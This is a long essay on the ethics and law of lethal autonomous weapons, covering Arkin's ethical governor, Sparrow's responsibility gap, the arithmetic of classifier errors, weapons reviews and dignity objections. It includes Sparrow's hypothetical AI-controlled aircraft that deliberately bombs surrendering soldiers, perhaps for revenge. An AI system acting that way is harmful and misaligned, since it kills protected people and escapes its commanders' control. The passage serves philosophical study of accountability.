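Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is an anonymous US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) lists its findings. About 10% of the troops said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Some 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. On other questions, soldiers and marines differed:

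| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

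In the survey, angry troops were about twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat noncombatants, and units that had lost a member committed more violations. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were also twice as likely to have hit or kicked someone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* (2007).

An official in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* called anger a normal reaction to seeing friends killed, and said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That is hard to reconcile with the tenth of respondents who admitted abuse. Still, the survey supports Arkin's comparison less well than it may seem to, because it recorded attitudes, kicks and broken property but not unlawful killings. It therefore provides no rate of such killings to compare with a robot's.

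Arkin also thinks it unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law under fire, even with training. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, included plans for better ethics training. A 2011 study in *The Lancet* by Christopher Warner and colleagues examined an American brigade in Iraq before and after a short ethics course. The share of soldiers who admitted needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%. These are self-reports from one brigade, but they suggest that the human standard can improve too.

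Arkin has several reasons for expecting future robots to do better. They do not need to protect themselves, so they can hold their fire when they are unsure. They will have better sensors, combine information faster and feel no fear or anger. They can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin believes this tendency contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their abuses, which might deter some of them.

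Several of these advantages do not require autonomy. A remotely controlled robot can also hold its fire without endangering anyone, carry the same sensors, and record the same abuses. Autonomy mainly adds speed and removes the operator's emotions, including compassion.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin called his research "baby-steps". He did not expect lethal autonomous robots to be ready soon for counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. He had in mind robots that would assist human soldiers with narrow tasks in wars between states. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, but thought an outright ban premature. If robots came to outperform soldiers, he argued, there might be a moral duty to use them, just as Human Rights Watch had urged armies to use precision-guided bombs in cities.

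### The ethical governor

Arkin's group also built a prototype. It takes its name from the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe limits. The ethical governor is a program that sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it handles a proposed attack:

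1. The control software proposes to fire. By then a human must have authorised the use of force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The governor turns data from sensors, maps and intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". If the robot is not certain enough what the target is, it does not fire, though it can move to get a better view.
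3. The governor checks the attack against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on using force. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It then checks whether the mission's orders oblige the robot to attack such a target. If no order does, the robot holds its fire, even though the attack would be lawful.
5. It estimates collateral damage by searching through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The more important the target, the more harm the program tolerates.
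6. If it finds an acceptable combination, it lets the robot fire. Otherwise it blocks the attack and informs the operator.

The group tested the governor only in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral and its control software proposed an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the programmers had rated the convoy important enough to justify limited civilian harm.

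The programmers had also invented the weapons data and the table of acceptable harm. More importantly, the software assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, which Arkin and his colleagues admitted was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. The simulations therefore show that a program can apply rules to facts that somebody supplies, but not that a robot could establish those facts in a war.

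A companion program, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot after unexpected harm. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it observes with its earlier estimate. If the damage is clearly worse, the program raises a number that the group calls guilt, although the group stresses that the robot feels nothing. The increase is *a* × (*β* − *θ*), where *β* is a weighted sum of friendly casualties, civilian casualties and damage beyond what the target's importance allowed, *θ* is a threshold set for the robot, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1. As the guilt number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it can use none of them until humans have reviewed the mission, although an operator can override the block.

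This safeguard can be weaker for an important mission, because the factor *a* can be smaller, so the same civilian deaths add less to the total. It also works only if the robot recognises its victims as civilians. If it mistook a farmer for a fighter before firing, it may well make the same mistake afterwards. In the simulated test, ground troops, not the robot, discovered that the first bomb had killed two noncombatants.

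In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe another component, the responsibility advisor, which informs the operator. Before a mission, the operator must read the justification for every order that would oblige the robot to kill, and tick a box to accept each one. The program also shows what ethicists thought of similar past missions. Anyone who overrides a prohibition must explicitly accept responsibility, and military lawyers would receive a message so that they could review the decision. Philosophers dispute whether ticking a box makes someone fairly answerable for what the robot does.

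The US Army paid for this research, but Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback". In a 2017 paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, he described similar systems by other groups, including an undersea vehicle that checked its missions for forbidden areas. He thought battlefield use was probably still a decade or two away.

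### Sharkey's objections

Sharkey's first objection is that a robot's sensors do not detect whether someone is a civilian. A camera or heat sensor can pick out a human shape and perhaps a rifle, but civilians may also carry rifles, as in Waziristan, and fighters can hide theirs. Human Rights Watch adds that soldiers often have to understand what people intend. It gives the example of a frightened mother who runs shouting towards her two children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably understand this, but a robot in the soldier's place might register only two armed figures and a third running at it.

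Sharkey argued that better sensors would not be enough, because the law gives programmers no usable definition of a civilian. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or certain similar groups. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the person as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but lawyers disagree about what that covers. A farmer who plants a bomb at night may regain that protection by the next morning.

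Sharkey separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the bomb and the angle that will do the least damage, which is a calculation that Arkin's governor is designed to make. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given how many civilians may die and what the attack would achieve. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so Sharkey thinks a commander has to weigh them in context. The governor instead uses a table written in advance.

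Sharkey also asked how anyone could fully test such a system against enemies who adapt and behave unpredictably. If it met enemy robots running programs that the system's designers did not know, nobody could foresee the result.

### Replies from lawyers and Sparrow's two rounds

Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, answered critics of autonomous weapons in 2013 by distinguishing whether a weapon is lawful from whether a particular use of it is lawful. A weapon is unlawful as indiscriminate only if nobody could aim it at a military target in any circumstances. A robot that cannot tell farmers from fighters would be illegal to release in a village, but a commander could lawfully send it against tanks in an empty desert. Schmitt also pointed out that the US military already had an established method for estimating civilian harm. Humans could set cautious limits beforehand on how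 much harm each kind of target would justify, and update them as the battle changed.

This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are illegal as a class. It works less well for proportionality, because military advantage can change quickly. Destroying a bridge may be worthwhile while enemy tanks are approaching it but gain almost nothing an hour after they have crossed. Limits a commander sets in the morning may suit a short mission but not a weapon that searches for days.

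Two other American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, argued in essays from 2012 and 2013 that weapons would become autonomous gradually, through functions such as missile defence, so there would be no clear point at which to impose a ban. They treated compliance with distinction and proportionality as an engineering question that nobody could settle in advance, and warned that a ban might rule out machines that would harm fewer civilians. They wanted governments to develop common standards and apply them from the design stage. Their proposal depends on governments rejecting any of their own weapons that fail those standards.

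Sparrow supports a ban but concedes a good deal to Arkin. His *Robots and Respect* (2016) divides the dispute into two rounds. In the first, critics pointed out how hard it is to identify a legitimate target. Even a soldier is not one if he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and a wounded man can look much like one lying in ambush. Arkin answered with the ethical governor and human supervision. Sparrow rejects the governor because he does not think ethics consists of clear rules with a fixed order of priority. He rejects supervision because a robot that has to call a human loses much of its military value, which lies in speed and in working without a radio link, and because the robot would need the judgement it lacks to know when to call.

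Arkin has two better replies in the second round. The first is that robots could work in restricted settings with few civilians, such as submarine warfare. Sparrow accepts this and concludes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. The second is that robots only have to do better than human soldiers, which Sparrow disputes. He argues that an army could not excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that others usually kill three. He thinks we are entitled to expect perfect compliance from humans, even if they seldom achieve it.

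His example works for deliberate or negligent killing, but the law does not treat every mistaken killing as a crime. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions and to judge reasonably on the information available. If tests showed that a robot made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same situation, choosing the soldiers would need a justification too. Sparrow justifies that choice by arguing that killing by machine disrespects its victims, however accurate the machine is.

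### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

Suppose 1,000 people live in a village and 10 of them are fighters. A classifier correctly identifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 fighters as targets. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 990 civilians, which is another 9.9 people. About half of the people it flags are therefore civilians.

The overall accuracy figure does not show this. Software that labelled everyone in the village a civilian would also be right 99% of the time, without finding a single fighter. The figure that matters is the share of flagged people who are fighters, which depends on how common fighters are. If 100 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same classifier would flag 99 of them and only 9 civilians.

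A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. In that case, requiring both checks to agree would leave about 9.8 fighters and 0.1 civilians flagged. But errors usually have a cause, such as a spade that looks like a rifle from above, and the classifier will probably misidentify the same spade again.

A soldier who made errors at the same rates would also pick out as many civilians as fighters, so the arithmetic does not refute Arkin. It does show how accurate anyone has to be where fighters are rare. When there is a one-in-two chance that someone is a civilian, their status is clearly in doubt, and the law forbids attacking them.

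Armies now look for fighters in data as well as through sensors. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Israel's Lavender, which scores people using phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Israel says that humans approve every strike, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, and that officers who checked a sample found that about 10% were not militants. At that rate, up to 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called its systems tools for analysts.

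### Tanks and radars

The result is usually better when the targets are tanks, because their distinctive shape, heat pattern and radar signature should make good software much less likely to confuse them with cars. But if 10 tanks stood among 990 cars and the software had the same 99% accuracy, half of its targets would still be cars. If it mistook only one car in 10,000 for a tank, it would find about 10 tanks per search and wrongly choose a car about once in every ten searches. There may also be few cars on a battlefield that civilians have left. Radars can be even easier to identify, because many military ones emit signals that civilian equipment does not.

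Even so, rare errors add up when a weapon encounters many objects it should not attack. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, enough that even a very unlikely failure could be expected to destroy a friendly plane.

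Identifying a target correctly does not settle whether an attack on it is proportionate. Horowitz (2016) notes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that Israel's Harpy will strike a radar whether it is on a military base or on top of a school. The person who launches the weapon has to know what else is in the area and that this will not change before it strikes.

### Testing and legal review of AI-enabled weapons

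Some of the technical objections are now out of date. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that robots able to tell a rifle from a stick were still on the horizon. Image-recognition software can now make that distinction in good conditions, and large AI models can describe a scene and reason about what the people in it are doing, so critics can no longer assume that a machine is unable to take context into account. But the largest models run in data centres, and a small drone that has lost its radio link must rely on whatever software it can carry. The dispute is therefore now about how often a particular weapon makes mistakes in the conditions where armies will use it, and how armies can find out.

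Wood and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether "AI" in general could follow the laws of war. They discuss weapons with "last mile" autonomy, which find or follow a target only at the end of an attack that a human has planned. The Ukrainian company TAF Drones, for example, sells a module that keeps a drone on target after jamming cuts its link to the operator. They think the concerns about such weapons are mostly about reliability, predictability and the risk of hitting the wrong target.

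Wood and colleagues cite the South Korean Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile whose software, trained on more than 800,000 images, can pick out stationary targets without the operator in an emergency. They calculate that the images equal less than ten hours of film and question whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since 800,000 varied photographs can teach software far more than ten hours of continuous video. But the number of images is weak evidence of reliability either way. A buyer would need to know how the missile performs in weather, terrain and camouflage missing from the training images.

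Good evidence of that kind takes a lot of testing. If software examines 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake, statisticians can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, as in the tank example, it would have to examine about 30,000 without a mistake. Simulation makes such large numbers practical, and the German company Helsing used it to train Centaur, software that flew a Gripen fighter against a piloted one in 2025 with a supervising pilot on board. But results from simulated tests may not hold in real use if the simulation is inaccurate.

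Sharkey's worry about adaptive enemies also remains. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in a 2023 book how American marines tried to approach a person-detecting system without being noticed. Some turned somersaults, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the system detected none of them. Newer software might well do better, but the marines succeeded by doing things the system's designers had not anticipated.

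The legal safeguard is the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Heyns described it in a 2013 report, reproduced in the ICRC casebook, as "internal introspection, not external inspection". The review depends on states' good faith, and they do not have to disclose the results. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1947, although it is not a party to the protocol. Only a minority of states are known to have a formal procedure. Heyns suggested that governments at least explain how they conduct their reviews.

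Machine learning makes these reviews harder. Arkin and his colleagues kept it out of the governor so that people could read and correct every rule. A modern target-recognition network has no such list of rules, so reviewers have to rely much more on test results. Those results can go out of date, because a manufacturer may retrain the software after each encounter with new camouflage, and an update that fixes one mistake can introduce another. Reviewers therefore need a way to tell which updates change the weapon enough to require a new review.

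States have put reliability requirements into the draft UN text on autonomous weapons, but national testing offices would have to do most of the checking that weapons meet them. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half, saying this would save money and speed up the delivery of weapons.

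## Who answers for a killing by a machine

An autonomous weapon could pass its legal review and still kill people whom the laws of war protect. A court could try a soldier who did that deliberately. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that armies should not use such weapons because, when one kills protected people, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is mostly about civilian machines.

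### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary product specifies how it will behave, and the user takes control of it on that basis. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. For example, a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm may be unable to keep it from falling into a hole, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

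Matthias next imagines a Mars vehicle that steers itself and learns which terrain is easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, no command from the operator caused the accident. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered after landing. Matthias expects such cases to become more common for two reasons. Neural networks contain no readable rules, which also makes weapons reviews harder, and a system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors to improve.

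An army can avoid the second problem by buying weapons whose software does not change in the field, but the first affects any weapon that uses a neural network. In a note, Matthias discusses a self-learning lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. He concedes that even if the manufacturer could not have predicted this, it might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. People can therefore be responsible for putting a machine into use even if they could not foresee what it would do, and most replies to Sparrow build on this idea.

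### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It understood the situation and acted for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that other robots should be avenged. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, so a human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

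Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death in it. Without that responsibility, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and rules such as distinction have no force unless they bind some identifiable person. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

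He then rules out the three candidates in turn, starting with the programmers. They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever used it anyway is responsible. More importantly, an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

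The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but do not determine what it does, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish someone for another agent's choice.

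That leaves the machine, which we could hold responsible only if we could punish it. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. If a machine could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but do not understand enough to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using the weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer who has to answer for them.

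Who is responsible depends on how much the aircraft decides for itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the journal that published Sparrow's, calls it incoherent to suppose that a machine makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Child soldiers suggest that this combination is possible, since they make decisions for which they may not be responsible. But current targeting software has no motives such as revenge. If it bombed a surrendering column, it would probably be because it did not recognise a white flag. The aircraft would then be unpredictable without being an agent, and Sparrow's own comparison with artillery would suggest that the officer is responsible.

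Sparrow thought requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem only until armies dropped the requirement. He also saw that approval might not be enough. A fighter pilot who fires because a computer has labelled an aircraft hostile is relying on a judgement he cannot check in time. The same worry applies to officers who approve targets from a software-generated list.

### Three causes of the same attack

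Whether anyone is to blame for the attack on the surrendering soldiers depends on what caused it. Suppose first that tests had shown the software often fails to recognise surrender. If the manufacturer hid the results, it is to blame. If it reported them and the army sent the aircraft out anyway, the officials and commanders who knew are to blame. Neither case leaves a responsibility gap, which is consistent with Sparrow's argument.

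Now suppose the manufacturer designed and tested the software for attacking tanks in open desert, and a commander sends the aircraft over a retreating army whose units have been surrendering all day. He does not know how the aircraft will react to them and does not ask. He has taken a serious risk with prisoners' lives without good reason, even though he never wanted to kill them. Horowitz argues against Sparrow that whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to make sure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave properly. A commander who knows he cannot predict a weapon's behaviour therefore has a reason not to launch it.

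Responsibility is hard to assign when nobody could have foreseen the error. Suppose the army tested the aircraft on thousands of simulated surrenders and used it only where it had performed well. Some soldiers then surrender by waving foil emergency blankets, and the software mistakes the glare for missile launches. The commander knew errors were possible but had good evidence that they were rare. Horowitz doubts it would be fair to hold him accountable for a malfunction that was not his fault, although doing so would make commanders more careful.

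In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check". It partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because volunteers know what they are agreeing to. But accepting punishment for an act does not make someone guilty of it, so the victims' relatives would see a person held responsible who had done nothing wrong.

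### A tolerable rate of failure

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that Sparrow's responsibility gap would arise in war. They think his comparison with child soldiers counts against him. Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants in the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa, are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent to do it is negligent, just as it would be to let a learner drive alone.

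Simpson and Müller find a different gap in responsibility, which they think is acceptable. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If it collapses because a builder put too much sand in the concrete, or because someone drove a seven-tonne truck over it when the marked limit was five, that person is to blame. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because making it stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For some products, a regulator can check it only by counting failures across many users. If the accepted rate of hallucinations from a malaria drug is one in 1,000 patients, a single case proves little.

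For autonomous weapons, governments would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it and commanders would have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Simpson and Müller would tolerate the remaining errors only if the weapon exposes enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

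To show why they do not simply count lives, they borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman and extend it. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. Three policies could reduce the number:

| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 |
| Cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
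| Remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the other half | 10 |

The second policy saves more lives than the first, but a million people can object that it makes them five times as likely to die for the benefit of others. The third is unequal but leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like the third policy, because the attacker's soldiers would be out of danger and the enemy's civilians would be safer than before.

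The case of the surrendering soldiers shows how demanding this test is. If an aircraft killed fewer civilians than human pilots do but was worse at recognising surrender, it would be like the second policy, and soldiers who surrendered would have good grounds for complaint. The comparison with an all-human army also assumes that the attack would have happened anyway. If a government attacks only because it has robots, civilians are worse off than they would have been. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and leave it open. Civilians under attack also have no say over the tolerance level that an enemy government sets, whereas people who use a bridge can usually vote for the government that regulates it.

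Their argument is still a good answer to Sparrow's claim that nobody could be held responsible. Commanders would answer for attacks that went as planned and for errors caused by carelessness. If the remaining deaths, which were nobody's fault, were rare, they would resemble the accidents Sparrow already accepts. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under leading theories and how much people strongly intuit should be assigned. On that definition, some gaps may remain only because people want someone to blame when nobody is at fault.

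### Moral blame, crimes and the responsibility of states

A person can deserve blame without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation when no individual is to blame. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concentrates on personal liability and concludes that most people who use or make autonomous weapons would escape it.

A crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. The aircraft could carry out the act but not have the state of mind, and international courts try only human beings. According to Human Rights Watch, its operator would be directly liable only if he deployed it intending to commit a crime. The commander who recklessly sent it over the retreating army might escape conviction by the International Criminal Court, whose statute generally requires intent and knowledge. National law can be stricter. Many countries punish reckless killing,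 and military courts can convict officers of neglecting their duties.

Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying this rule, known as command responsibility, to a robot:

- The robot cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent.
- The commander may have no warning of what it is about to do.
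- Nobody can punish a robot, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- The commander may lack effective control, for instance after losing the radio link.

The first obstacle arises because Human Rights Watch compares the robot to a soldier. If the robot is treated as a weapon instead, a prosecutor can directly examine the commander's decision to use it. Human Rights Watch replies that the commander would probably not have foreseen the harm, but that argument would not protect a commander who knew of a defect. The second obstacle is more serious, because a robot could commit several unlawful killings before anyone had a duty to stop it. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's error would count as a warning about others of the same model. It should if they run the same software, and one report could then alert every commander who uses them.

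Victims would find it hard to sue. American law protects the government from claims over combat, events abroad and policy choices, which probably include the choice of weapons. Manufacturers are usually protected too if they followed government-approved specifications and did not hide a known danger. These rules also apply to weapons that people control, and autonomy would give defendants another excuse in a system that already holds few people to account. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American courts rejected the families' claims against both the government and the manufacturer of the ship's air defence system. No one was held personally accountable either when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, as Horowitz points out.

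The state that used the weapon is the easiest party to hold responsible, and Human Rights Watch agrees. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, including launching an autonomous aircraft. Making the state pay is difficult. In the Vincennes case, the United States agreed in 1996 to give the victims' families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability. Human Rights Watch also objects that paying compensation does not condemn the guilty person or deter others.

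### What better law could fix

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the earlier debate was too narrow because it was mostly about culpability, which means deserving blame for a wrong. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the gap as impossible to close, and Simpson and Müller "deflationists" for playing it down. They also describe three other gaps. Users may be unable to explain their own decisions because they do not understand the software. Public bodies may be unable to explain theirs to citizens, especially if a private company built the system. Engineers or managers may not see preventing harm as part of their job. In the surrender case, an investigator might find that the officer cannot say why the aircraft attacked, the ministry cannot get the answer from its supplier, and the engineers thought surrender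 was the army's responsibility.

Law could help with much of this. States could make it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly, which would cover the commander in the case of the retreating army. They could require every weapon to record what its sensors detected and why it fired, and make armies suspend a model after a serious error until they understand the cause. They could name the person who must approve each deployment. Victims could receive compensation without proving fault, as people injured by vaccines already can in some countries. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to such a scheme, and rightly says that compensation is different from accountability.

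A law can require a person or a state to pay compensation for an error that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, but it cannot make anyone deserve blame for it. Punishing an officer who took every reasonable precaution would only create a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against relying on legal rules alone, because engineers and commanders have to understand their duties and be willing to carry them out.

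In diplomacy, the worry about a responsibility gap led to the principle that humans remain responsible. The draft text before the United Nations expert group in March 2026 recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Under this principle, a government cannot excuse an unlawful attack by saying that the software decided. But Sparrow also held that machines could not be responsible, and he argued for the gap partly on that basis. Ruling out the machine does not establish which human should answer, or whether that person had enough control to deserve blame.

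The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principle but told the expert group that it was not enough. In *Box V* (2026), its statement on that part of the draft, the coalition said that responsibility can be meaningful only if humans have meaningful control over the weapon. It also supported measures to help users understand how their weapons work. Some philosophers go further and require that investigators be able to trace what a weapon did to a person who understood it. If states adopted only the general principle, the reckless commander could still tell a court that he had never known how the aircraft would react to a white flag.

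## Human dignity and public opinion

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would think it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill even if it obeyed the laws of war and a named officer answered for everything it did. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) reports that the ICRC separates this kind of objection from those about the limits of technology, which depend on assumptions about what machines can do. Peter Asaro, Christof Heyns and Robert Sparrow each tried to explain what would be wrong with the killing itself.

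### Asaro on human deliberation

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, distinguishes whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from whether it should make them at all. He proposes a treaty principle that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about that life, each time force is used. Whoever decides must be trained, well informed and accountable, and must have time to think. A badly trained person who confirms targets from a list on a screen may be "no better than an automaton", so requiring a human to press a button would not be enough to meet the principle.

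Asaro thinks the laws of war already imply this principle because they were written for people, who have to interpret them. Under ICRC guidance, for example, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only through an act that is likely to cause serious enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Judging this requires understanding causes and intentions. Asaro compares it to a trial, where the defendant can question a rule and whether it fits his case. He would not accept a computer as a judge however well it performed, and he holds that commanders can delegate their authority to kill only to other responsible humans.

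The comparison with a trial is weak for enemy soldiers, who get no hearing before a human shoots them either. The law usually lets an attacker kill them simply for belonging to the enemy's forces. The principle also depends on how specific the human decision must be. An artillery officer who shells a trench chooses a place and a group without deciding about each man in it. If that is specific enough, an officer's decision to launch an autonomous weapon against a small, well-understood area may be too.

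Asaro replies to Arkin's claim that robots might spare more civilians by arguing that if software became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, armies should use it to advise soldiers. That would preserve most of the benefit where there is time to consider the advice. But sometimes a soldier would overrule a correct warning, and civilians would die because the army had kept a human in charge. Anderson and Waxman wrote that the moral objection ultimately rests on a principle that one either accepts or does not, and in such cases they seem to be right.

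### Heyns on reducing people to targets

In his 2013 report to the United Nations, Heyns asked whether it would be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using such machines. Heyns (2017) based the argument on the rights to life and dignity, which he thinks enemy fighters keep even when the law allows others to kill them. He drew on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which explicitly protects dignity.

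The right to life forbids arbitrary killing. People who program or activate an autonomous weapon decide in advance to kill, based on hypothetical cases. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which prevents the judge from considering the particular defendant. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because the law violated the passengers' dignity.

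Heyns argues that an autonomous weapon harms its target's dignity by treating the person as an object to be destroyed, who cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity. He concedes that targets in modern war seldom have a real chance to do so, but thinks the hope of doing so matters. Soldiers sometimes decline to kill when the law allows it. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a crippled American bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. Heyns argues that autonomous weapons also harm the dignity of the people in whose name they kill, because those people give up a moral choice.

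His legal comparisons fit civilians better than soldiers. The condemned prisoner is already in custody and the airline passengers had done nothing, while an enemy soldier is usually still a threat. The argument from mercy is partly a prediction about how human soldiers will behave, so one has to weigh Stigler's mercy against the conduct of the troops in Arkin's survey who admitted hitting or kicking noncombatants. An army could also program its robots to spare crippled bombers, but only if someone anticipated the case.

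Heyns is less strict than Asaro about how closely a human must be involved. He imagines a robot that enters a building to kill a commander whom humans have identified, and spares civilians whom a bomb would have killed. He thinks humans might have enough control over such an attack, but he would still consider a general ban if the weapon were likely to be misused elsewhere.

### Sparrow on respect for the enemy

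Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to someone must be directed at him as a person, so that a relationship between persons survives. That relationship seems to be missing when a machine picks the target. But Sparrow sees a difficulty, because if the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between its victims and the officer who launched it. That officer does not know whom she will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away.

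Sparrow asks what sending a robot to kill someone expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow believes, citing an opinion survey, that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows it. He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like. In his interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he accepted that people may one day stop seeing this use of robots as disrespectful, which is why he wants to strengthen the convention now.

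### Bombs, mines and the dead

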